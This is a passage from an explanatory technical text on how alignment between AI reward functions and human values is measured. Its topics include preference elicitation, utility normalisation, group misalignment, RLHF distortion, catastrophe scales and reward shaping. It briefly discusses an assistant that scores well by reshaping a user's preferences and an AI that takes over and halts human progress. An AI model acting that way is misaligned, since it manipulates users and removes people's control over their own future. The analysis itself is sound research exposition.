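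People's answers also depend on how the questions are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence on this. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also change depending on whether they choose, give a rating or name a price. People sometimes lie too, and Stuart Armstrong gives politics and courtrooms as examples in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He also says that stated and revealed preferences can both be wrong.

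Judgements made after reflection seem more trustworthy. The usual ideal is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person has revised their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree. Armstrong doubts that this is a good target. Very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily, as do flat ones that rank everything equally, so aiming for equilibrium may strip out much of what a person cares about. He argues that if people with very different values all ended up with the same ones, the process would have discarded most of their original values.

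The result may also depend on which arguments people hear as they reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about what was rational in a puzzle about risky choices. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A reflective H therefore needs a rule for which arguments the person hears and when the reflection stops.

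Using a trained model still requires choosing a source of human values, because the model reflects the source used to train it. A reward model trained on Mara's evenings would score the phone above friends, and P would then look almost perfect. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing proxies with a stand-in, but the stand-in's error ε has to be measured against something, which must also be chosen. When the training data come from many people, the model may not represent any one of them. Gölz and colleagues describe it as the utility function that best fits everyone's answers at once, which they attribute to a "mythical user".

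### The case against a utility function

Perhaps no better source would help, because people's values don't have the form of a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject four ideas that they find throughout alignment research: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that being rational means maximising expected utility, that alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that alignment with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

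Part of their case is that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, which a model that adds only random noise to perfect choice can't represent. Adding known biases to the model doesn't solve this, since researchers may have missed some. Learning the biases from data raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

Another part concerns completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that a person has no common scale for them. Suppose someone can't decide between moving abroad for work and staying near ageing parents, and a slightly higher salary wouldn't settle it. Neither option is better for this person, but they aren't equal either, because then any small improvement to one would decide the matter. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal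 or one is larger.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several replacements, including utilities that are vectors or intervals instead of single numbers. A related option is to represent someone's values by a set of utility functions and to call one outcome better only if all of them agree. Comparisons between proxies then become partial as well. If Mara is truly torn, and both H and P belong to the set, the regrets when all four outcomes are available are as follows:

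| | Regret by H | Regret by P |
|---|---|---|
| AI maximises P | 6 | 0 |
| AI maximises Q | 0 | 1 |

Each proxy is better than the other on one of the two standards, so neither counts as more aligned. Adding up the rows would rank them, but it would assume a common scale that Mara doesn't have.

The most fundamental objection is that people form preferences from reasons and from concepts such as fairness or loyalty, and a list of utilities leaves those reasons out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake. They still see a place for learned reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. This proposal would change what we measure, because an assistant can fail its user by breaking a confidence even if it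 satisfies the user's preferences well.

Alignment can be measured without utilities. *How to measure value alignment in AI* (Peterson and Gärdenfors, 2023) represents values and norms as regions in a geometric space, where similar cases lie close together, and bases its measures of alignment on that geometry.

### Preferences that change

An AI may change a person's values, whatever form they take. Suppose Mara has utility function H when she starts using an AI assistant, and a year later her preferences match P. If the assistant now arranges an evening on the phone, its regret is 6 under H and 0 under P. If developers score the assistant by her present preferences, it can do well by making her want whatever is easiest to supply. Kanwal and Tran point out that defining alignment as only satisfying the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one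 that has shaped what they want.

They base this on three claims about preferences. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. They change with age and circumstances, and as a decision gets nearer. People also partly construct their preferences through interaction, including by choosing. For example, after a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

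Standard training methods already give priority to people's preferences at a particular moment, usually implicitly. Kanwal and Tran summarise an analysis by Carroll and colleagues in which learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had at the start, learning from human feedback favours judgements made after the interaction, and recommender systems favour engagement in the moment. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it.

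Kanwal and Tran's own proposal treats the person's preferences as part of the state, along with the world and the person's beliefs. The AI's actions and the way it presents them can then change all three. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end, stay below some threshold. On its own, this limit would allow an assistant to teach Mara to love her phone, because she would judge the outcome by the preferences the assistant had created. Partly for this reason, Kanwal and Tran want further limits, including bounds on manipulation and on conflict between the layers. They present the scheme as a starting point and leave most of its quantities undefined.

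### Why build a utility function anyway?

Armstrong agrees with much of this criticism. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He still wants to combine them into a utility function, mainly for stability, because other kinds of preferences tend to drift, possibly in directions nobody would have chosen. He also argues that people without a utility function lose value pointlessly, and that they will move towards having one as they gain more control over their own minds.

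The standard illustration of such a loss is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This person would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. The illustration works well against circular preferences but less well against incomplete ones, because someone who can't rank two options can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than what they have already given up.

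Armstrong's method starts from *partial preferences*, which are small comparisons that people make in their heads with everything else held fixed, such as wanting to go to the cinema with a friend instead of alone. The method weights these preferences, then adds together those about the world. This settles most contradictions, since few preferences are exact opposites. Preferences about one's own identity are more fragile, so the method combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. People's preferences about their preferences can override these defaults. If Mara wishes she were less attached to her phone, that wish would reduce the weight of the attachment and move the result from P towards H.

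Assuming that values are located in people's mental models avoids the impossibility result, because mental models are not behaviour. This assumption is itself normative, and it requires knowledge of what goes on inside people's heads. Armstrong considers underdefined values the hardest problem. People have no preferences about situations they have never considered, so a utility function has to fill the gaps by extending their preferences about familiar ones. Two reasonable procedures for doing this could produce versions of H that agree about everyday life but differ widely about a transformed world. A measured distance between H and a proxy is least meaningful in such a world, and Armstrong advises against going so far from ordinary life that our moral categories start to break down.

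### Aligned with whom?

So far H has belonged to one person. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. LaCroix borrows from the economics of delegation to distinguish three sources of misalignment: the system's objective may not match its principal's goals, the principal may lack information about what the system is doing, and different principals may want different things. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, so a transparent system that performs very well can still serve one group and harm another.

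LaCroix infers that alignment is mainly a matter for governance, because institutions have to decide whose objectives count. A more modest lesson for measurement is that anyone reporting a score for closeness to H has to say whose values H represents, because a system can be close to the developer's H and far from the H of the people it affects.

One way to keep the people separate is to measure the conflict among them. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define the misalignment of a group, which may contain both people and AI systems, separately for each *problem area*, such as grocery shopping. Each member i has a goal gᵢ in that area and a weight wᵢ, from 0 to 1, for how much the area matters to them. A number c(gᵢ, gⱼ), also from 0 to 1, gives the probability that two goals are incompatible. Misalignment is then

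the average, over all pairs of members, of c(gᵢ, gⱼ) × √(wᵢwⱼ).

If all the weights are 1, this is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. Kierans and colleagues use the unweighted average of the area scores as the score for several areas.

Suppose three flatmates must spend an evening together and can bring about only one of the four outcomes. Mara has utility function H, Ben has P and Cleo has Q. Each flatmate's goal is their favourite outcome, so different goals are incompatible.

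| Pair | Conflict if all four outcomes are available | Conflict if A is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Mara and Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Mara and Cleo | 0 | 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When all four outcomes are available, Mara and Cleo want A and Ben wants B. Without A, Mara and Ben want B and Cleo wants D. The score is 2/3 in both cases, although a different pair agrees in each. If Ben cares much less about the evening than the others and has a weight of 0.25, each of his conflicts counts for √0.25 = 0.5. The score with all four outcomes then falls to (0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3.

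Kierans and colleagues give a three-member example of a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. They assign mild conflicts to grocery shopping and stronger ones to household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases. The misalignment scores are 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. They chose the conflict values and weights to illustrate the method, and they leave open how to learn an agent's goals from data. They also report that when a group is split evenly among k incompatible goals, misalignment approaches (k − 1)/k as the group grows. A small group can score higher, as when three people with three different goals score 1 rather than 2/3.

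The measure describes a group, which limits its use for judging an AI. If an AI that seeks A joins the three flatmates, misalignment falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the flatmates disagree as much as before. With a hundred copies of that AI, it falls to about 0.02, because nearly every random pair consists of two copies. Counting only the pairs of one person and the AI is a more informative way to compare AI systems. By that count, an AI that seeks A conflicts with one of the three people, and an AI that seeks B conflicts with two. Goals are also coarser than utilities, so Mara and Cleo count as fully aligned while A is available, even though they disagree about everything else.

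### How much average utility do comparisons lose?

Another approach merges everyone into one reference by averaging their utilities. This requires a common scale for different people, which raises its own problems. Gölz and colleagues assume that such a scale exists and that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. They ask how much average utility a training method can achieve using only comparisons. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

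Each user answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. If each user gives a single answer, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with infinitely many users, provided that there are enough possible responses to choose from. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. The more reliably people pick what they prefer, the worse the guarantee becomes, because reliable answers contain less information about how strongly people feel.

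The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. Take β = 5, and suppose that 20% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. When the special response is compared with another, the minority nearly always chooses it, while the majority, whose preference is weak, chooses against it only 62% of the time. The special response therefore wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of their comparisons with each other, because everyone is indifferent between them. Since every comparison looks like a coin toss, no method can tell which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states more generally that identical comparison data can come from populations with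 fundamentally different welfare.

Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. The most common one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everybody's answers and then optimises it. Gölz and colleagues show that if the AI can choose any response, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit (6.4 for β = 5), but RLHF doesn't achieve the limit itself. In practice, developers keep the trained AI close to its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model is most accurate for the responses that appear most often in the comparisons. If the original AI almost never gives those responses, the trained AI has to choose among others whose scores may be badly wrong.

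An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, works without fitting a reward model. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other permitted lottery would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the limit exactly, whether or not the new system must stay close to the original.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower in real populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can assign different lotteries to different groups, reduced this to 1.08.

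Serving groups differently can even beat the benchmark. If half the users give one response a utility of 1 and the other 0, and the rest have the opposite preferences, any single lottery over the two responses yields an average utility of 1/2. Giving each half the response it prefers raises the average to 1. A single averaged H would rate the two responses as equally good and would not show that every user could get their preferred one.

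Researchers can also record how long people take to choose. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so response times contain some of the information that comparisons lose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that, in its model of how people decide, distortion approaches 1 as the data grow if response times are included.

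## Choosing the zero point and the unit

Because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, researchers *normalise* two functions before subtracting one from the other. They pick a statistic, such as the difference between the best and worst scores, and rescale each function so that this statistic equals 1.

### Range, mean and variance

For a utility function u over a list of outcomes, these are common ways to do it:

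- By range: (u − min) / (max − min). The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- By maximum and mean: (u − mean) / (max − mean). The average is 0 and the best outcome gets 1, so the unit is what someone gains by getting their favourite outcome instead of a random one.
- By variance: (u − mean) / standard deviation. The average is 0, and the unit is the typical distance from it.

H's scores for A, B, C and D are (10, 4, 2, 0). They become (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0) when normalized by range, (1, 0, −0.33, −0.67) by maximum and mean, and (1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07) by variance. All of these express the same preferences, but they lie at different distances from the two proxies, P (9, 10, 2, 0) and Q (10, 0, 2, 4). The STARC distances use another statistic, dividing each reward function by a norm, which measures its overall size.

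We now add a fifth outcome E, a serious accident, which scores −90 under H and −10 under both proxies. The table gives each proxy's straight-line distance from H after normalising both functions.

| Normalisation | P, without E | Q, without E | P, with E | Q, with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Maximum and mean | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Variance | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

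Every row reverses. By range, and by maximum and mean, Q is closer without E and P is closer with it. By variance, the change goes the other way. (The variance row always agrees with correlation, because the squared distance over n outcomes is then 2n(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation.)

On the range scale without E, H scores B at 0.4 and P scores it at 1, a large error of 0.6. With E at the bottom of the scale, H's scores for the four ordinary outcomes are 1, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, and P's error on B shrinks to 0.06. The variance row changes because H's scores for the four ordinary outcomes are now close together. Q's scores for these outcomes are also slightly closer together than P's, with a standard deviation of 3.7 against 4.3.

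None of this affects what an AI would choose when the outcome of each option is certain. E comes last on all three functions, so an AI picks it only when nothing else is available, and regret doesn't change. But given a choice between D for certain and a gamble between A and E, an AI that maximises H gambles only if the chance of E is below 10%. The limit is 47% for an AI that maximises P and 30% for one that maximises Q. E belongs in the comparison if the AI may face such gambles, but if the AI has no influence on the risk of an accident, including E only distorts the unit.

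### Giving each function an equal say

Much of the work on normalisation comes from a related problem, in which someone is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to act on a weighted average of several. In an example from Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, you are 99% sure of average utilitarianism, which values a world by its average wellbeing, and 1% sure of total utilitarianism, which values it by the sum. In an empty universe, you can create either one person with a utility of 2 or a thousand people with a utility of 1 each. The weighted averages are 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so you would create the thousand people, even though you hardly believe the theory that ranks that option higher. Normalising by range gives each theory's preferred option a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, so creating the single person wins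 by 0.99 to 0.01.

Armstrong checked the normalisations against several conditions. One is that a function and its exact opposite should get the same unit. Range and variance meet this condition, but maximum and mean don't. Another is that listing an option twice should change nothing, and variance fails this one. In the running example, if A is an evening with friends and we list evenings in the kitchen and in the living room separately, though nobody cares which, the correlation with H rises from 0.77 to 0.80 for P and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Q, so Q overtakes P.

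Variance also fails when the AI can observe something irrelevant before it acts. Suppose one function depends only on what the AI does on rainy days, and another only on what it does on dry days. If the AI can tell light clouds from dark ones, its plans can include different actions for rain under each. Many of those plans combine a good choice under light clouds with a bad one under dark clouds, so the first function's variance over all plans halves, while its range stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes its scores 41% larger, although neither function depends on the type of cloud.

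Range passes all these tests, although Armstrong considers it the crudest method. He finds maximum and mean more appealing because the purpose of an agent with a single utility function is to move the world from a random result to the best one. The worst outcome has no such role, and a method that depends on it may encourage extortion. One reader suggests in the comments that a dollar should have the same value on every theory. This avoids far-fetched outcomes, but it gives pathological results for a theory that gives dollars little value. A practical advantage of variance, also raised in the comments, is that a random sample is enough to estimate it, whereas finding the true maximum or minimum may require searching every possible policy.

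*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues for normalising by variance from the principle of equal say: theories that someone finds equally credible should have equal influence on decisions. Normalising by the gap between maximum and mean violates this principle for theories that are mirror images. For example, the gap is 2.5 for (10, 10, 10, 0) and 7.5 for (0, 0, 0, 10). Dividing each theory's scores by its gap makes the first theory's scores differ by three times as much as the second's.

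Their example against range involves a woman called Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer by lying. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Range treats the worst outcomes on both theories as equally bad, so Sophie must tell the truth because a lie on the absolutist theory counts as much as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one.

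Normalizing by variance gives less weight to theories that sort options into two large groups. Among 100 options, suppose one theory scores half of them 0 and half 1, while another scores 98 of them 0.5, one 0 and one 1. Both theories have a range of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation changes their ranges to 2 and about 14.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal arguments. A flat function, which scores every option the same, has no influence on a weighted average, so one can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest flat function. For H over A to D, the nearest flat function is (4, 4, 4, 4), at a straight-line distance of √56 = 7.48. With n options, this distance is √n times the standard deviation, so functions at equal distances have equal variances. The argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we counted only the largest single difference,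 equal distance would mean equal range, and if we added up the absolute differences, it would mean equal average deviation from the median.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose a theory gets a tiny amount of extra credence, and we don't know what the person's other theories favour. The chance that this switches the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between their utilities on that theory. A switch increases utility on that theory by the same gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance of the theory's utilities, so theories with the same variance get the same expected gain. If we cared only about the chance of a switch, we would equalise the average gap instead.

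These arguments apply directly when researchers build H out of several people's utility functions, since each person has a claim to equal influence. They apply less well to measuring the distance between H and a proxy, which doesn't involve dividing influence over a joint decision. The reasons for using variance in that case are practical, and its main drawback is that the result changes with the weights on the outcomes.

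### The permutation argument

For some pairs of functions, these methods all give the same weighted average. This is true of H and Q because both use the scores 10, 4, 2 and 0, and the only difference is that Q swaps the scores of B and D.

Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, turns uncertainty about values into uncertainty about facts. Suppose Mara has a 60% chance of having utility function H, which scores button B at 4 and button D at 0, and a 40% chance of having Q, which swaps those two scores. She could equally treat herself as certain of H but unsure of the labels on four buttons, with a 40% chance that someone has swapped the labels for B and D. Ordinary expected utility then values the button marked B at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 and the button marked D at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. These values match 0.6H + 0.4Q, with both functions left on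 their original scales. Range, mean and variance depend only on the list of scores, which is the same for H and Q, so normalising by any of them gives both functions the same unit and leads to the same choices.

With equal chances, symmetry alone would justify adding H and Q. The permutation argument extends this to unequal chances and to any reshuffling of the scores. It doesn't apply to H and P, because on a scale from 0 to 1, P's scores are 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and no reshuffling turns these into H's 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

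Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that the argument seems to assume too little to support its conclusion. The conversion requires matching the options with a second, relabelled set, and he suspected that another matching would give a different recommendation. Armstrong replied that it wouldn't. This is correct, because pressing a given button leads to the same two possible scores with the same probabilities however we label the buttons.

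Cotton-Barratt was still right to suspect a hidden assumption. The argument treats the two functions as the same function with its outcomes relabelled, and so assumes that the best outcome on one matters as much as the best outcome on the other. For example, one function might give 1 to saving a stranger's life and 0 to everything else, while another gives 1 to chocolate ice cream and 0 to everything else. The two sets of scores are identical, so the argument gives the functions equal weight. Anyone who thinks the first concern is more intense has to bring in a common scale from elsewhere. Armstrong claims only that the argument is suggestive, and notes that a method could give permuted functions equal weight and treat other functions differently.

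### One scale for every menu?

We could also normalise separately for each menu. On a menu of two outcomes, the better one would then get 1 and the worse one 0, so each proxy's total regret over the six pairs would equal the number of pairs it gets wrong.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such methods narrow and show that they lead to circular choices. In their example, someone has 40% credence in a theory that ranks the options C, B, A from best to worst, 30% in one that ranks them A, C, B, and 30% in one that ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, narrow methods choose the one favored by theories with more total credence. B therefore beats A with 70% credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%.

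They prefer broad methods, which set one scale across all the menus a person might face. This requires a probability for each menu, which they take from the person's prior, the probabilities held before any evidence comes in. They acknowledge that such a method would often be hard to apply. The probabilities make a large difference in the accident example. If A to D share the remaining weight equally, correlation favours P when E has less than about 1.5% of the total weight and Q when it has more. Range doesn't depend on the weight, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance affects the unit as much as a likely one.

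### What to measure a loss against

A loss also needs a reference value. In the earlier case where C would happen without the AI, P's choice of B, worth 4 on H, compares as follows with four possible references:

| Reference value | True utility | P's result in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 10 | 6 lower |
| Random action | 4 | equal |
| Inaction | 2 | 2 higher |
| Worst achievable | 0 | 4 higher |

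Regret uses the best achievable value as its zero point, so it can't show whether the AI helped or harmed people. If inaction were worth 9 instead of 2, P's regret would still be 6, even though the AI would have left people much worse off than inaction would have.

Dividing regret by the range from the worst achievable value to the best gives P a score of 0.6. But if the AI could also cause E, the range would be 100 and the same choice would score 0.06. The bottom of this scale is the outcome a capable and malicious AI would cause, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for most worries about alignment. The usual worry is that an AI causes a disaster as a by-product of pursuing something else. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest with no wish to hurt the animals in it, which is catastrophic for the animals but less bad than deliberate torture.

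Inaction marks the line between benefit and harm, and methods for limiting an AI's side effects often use it as their baseline. A robot that knocks over a vase and one that burns down the house both do worse than inaction, but measuring how much worse requires a second reference value.

Random action is a common zero point for game-playing systems. Mnih and colleagues (2015), for example, set it to 0 and human performance to 1. The effect of random action depends on the environment. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that presses keys at random changes almost nothing, so its result is close to that of inaction. Random commands to a chemical plant could be disastrous. A score of 0 would therefore describe a harmless system in Minecraft but a dangerous one at the plant.

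### Baseline and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues keep inaction as one reference value and propose a new one for the other end of the scale. Their *baseline value* is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent and the world continues from its present state. Their *orthogonal value* is the expected true return of a history of the world unrelated to human preferences. This history must be statistically independent of the true reward function and come from the simplest possible probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. If several programs tie for shortest, they use the first in alphabetical order.

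As Marklund and colleagues explain, the present world isn't independent of human preferences. People have spent a long time improving it and will continue to. Evolution has also fitted people to the world, which is why they want oxygen and find it in the air. The drop from baseline to orthogonal value is therefore roughly the loss of everything that makes the world suit people better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter would.

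For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

Performance is thus η-catastrophic when it destroys at least the fraction η of the difference between the two values. The largest η that fits is

(baseline − V) / (baseline − orthogonal),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. No positive affine transformation changes this fraction, because the two reference values settle both the zero point and the unit. The rule makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also write "η-catastrophic", but their η is a level of human value instead of a fraction.)

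The definition replaces one from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026), which also used two values. The upper value was the best that a policy could achieve with no information about the environment or the true reward function. For a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, this probably means falling over and lying there. The lower value was the best result of letting a very capable agent maximise a reward function chosen without that information. Catastrophe meant falling below a threshold between the two. The team later judged that this definition depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve in the environment, which is hard to establish.

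### The gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small artificial world. It is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. One random square is good and another is bad, and the reward at any square is

exp(−d₊²/50) − exp(−d₋²/50),

where d₊ and d₋ are its distances in steps from the good square and the bad one. The world starts fairly near the good square, as a result of past human effort. If nobody deploys the agent, people move the world one step closer to the good square 80% of the time and leave it where it is 20% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9.

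The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 is the value of staying at the starting square forever and 3.7 comes from the improvements people would make. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because each square is as likely to be near the good one as near the bad one, so a history independent of both gains as much as it loses on average.

An agent that takes over and always chooses to stay put has a performance of about 4.1, which gives a score of (7.8 − 4.1)/7.8 = 0.47. It destroys nothing that already exists, yet it is almost halfway to the bottom of the scale because it prevents all further progress. That may be the right score for an AI that permanently froze human development, but an AI that wrecked half of what people have built and then let them continue could get the same score.

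Two other kinds of difference also don't affect the score. Performance is an average over possible outcomes, so a design with a 10% chance of falling to 0 and a 90% chance of matching the baseline scores 0.1, the same as a design that is certain to lose a tenth of the baseline performance. The scale also stops at the orthogonal value, so an AI that reduces a Minecraft city to random blocks gets the same maximum score of 1 as an AI that fills the world with giant spider-shaped buildings for a designer who is terrified of spiders.

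### The prior and the programming language

Both reference values are averages over a prior, and Marklund and colleagues use the designer's prior. The agent's own beliefs would be a poor choice because they are part of the system being evaluated. The designer's prior covers ordinary uncertainty about the world and what they call specification uncertainty, which means that even a designer who could eventually write down their preferences as a program doesn't know at the start which program it will be.

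The result can change with this prior. Suppose the designer thinks the good square is probably close to the corner square (1, 1). A history that always stays at (1, 1) does not depend on where the good square actually is, but it now has a positive expected value. A very short program can also describe it. If it were the simplest history and its value were 3, the agent that stays put would score (7.8 − 4.1)/(7.8 − 3) = 0.77 instead of 0.47, with no change in its behaviour or in the baseline.

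The choice of programming language matters because it determines which distribution is simplest. In the example with Mara, treat H as known and let C, worth 2, be the baseline. When A is unavailable, an AI that maximises Q chooses D, worth 0. These are its scores under different assumptions about the simplest distribution over all five outcomes:

| Simplest distribution | Orthogonal value | Largest η for Q's choice of D |
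|---|---|---|
| Each outcome equally likely | −14.8 | 0.12 |
| Always D | 0 | 1 |
| Always E | −90 | 0.02 |
| Always A | 10 | rule doesn't apply |

With only five outcomes, the definition is useless unless there is a good reason for the choice of language. Marklund and colleagues intend it for worlds with so many states that hardly any short program describes a desirable one. In their Minecraft example, the world is a cube of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. In Python, the formula that makes every possible world equally likely takes 12 symbols. Another short program always produces a world full of air. They argue that 12 symbols are almost certainly too few to describe a beautiful city or spider-shaped buildings. On that view, every distribution this simple is far worse than the baseline and far better than the worst case, so it hardly matters which of them is the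 simplest.

They also prove a general limit. If describing a state takes C(x) symbols and describing a distribution takes C(p), the probability that the distribution gives to that state is at most

1 / s^(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c),

where s is the number of symbols in the language, the logarithm has base s, and c is a constant. Each extra symbol that a state requires thus divides the limit by s, and simple distributions can't concentrate on complicated states. But the language determines both c and which states count as complicated. One could design a language in which the best possible Minecraft city has the shortest description of all, and the orthogonal value could then exceed the baseline. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason why short programs in ordinary languages so rarely describe anything that people want.

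## Removing differences that do not affect behaviour

Normalising a utility function over outcomes removes its arbitrary zero point and unit. Reward functions, which score single steps, can also differ in timing. A developer can give part of a reward early and subtract it later, which changes almost every number but not what an agent should do. A distance that counts such changes partly measures the timing of rewards rather than a difference in aims.

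### Potential shaping

A hypothetical delivery robot is always at either a depot or a shop. At each step it either stays or drives to the other place, and it earns 1 for each trip from the depot to the shop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to keep driving back and forth. If the robot starts at the depot, this policy earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26.

Developers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this safely. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for every transition from s to s′:

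γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a potential of 0 at the depot and 10 at the shop, the robot's rewards become:

| Transition | Original reward | Added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The robot now gets 10 for reaching the shop, but loses 10 when it leaves and 1 for every step it waits there. Each round trip from the depot earns 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the return from driving back and forth is still 5.26.

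In general, the added rewards along a history s₀, s₁, s₂, … sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to 0 as T grows. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so the Φ(s₀) term shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case in which every state has the same potential. If γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to each reward.

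Other hints can lead to a worse policy. If the developer adds 2 for every step that ends at the shop, the rewards in the table's order become (0, 3, 0, 2). The policy that maximises these rewards makes one delivery and then waits at the shop forever, for a true return of 1 instead of 5.26. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any such addition may lead to worse policies.

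*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this result by treating potential shaping as a kind of gradient, much as the net change in height between two places doesn't depend on the route. If the environment is known, more changes to the reward are harmless. For instance, the reward for a transition that can't happen may take any value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

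Shaping can even make H look like P. Suppose an AI brings about one of the outcomes A to D and stays there, receiving H's score for that outcome (10, 4, 2 or 0) on arrival and nothing afterwards. A potential of −1.11 at A, 6.67 at B and 0 elsewhere changes the arrival rewards to P's scores (9, 10, 2, 0). It also adds 0.11 for each later step in A and subtracts 0.67 for each later step in B. These later rewards exactly cancel the changes to the arrival rewards, so the shaped function expresses the same preferences as H.

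Two reward functions that represent the same preferences can train a learner differently, and so produce different behaviour if training stops early. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is.

### EPIC: a standard form and a correlation

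Gleave and colleagues built a distance that ignores shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step is *canonicalisation*, which replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

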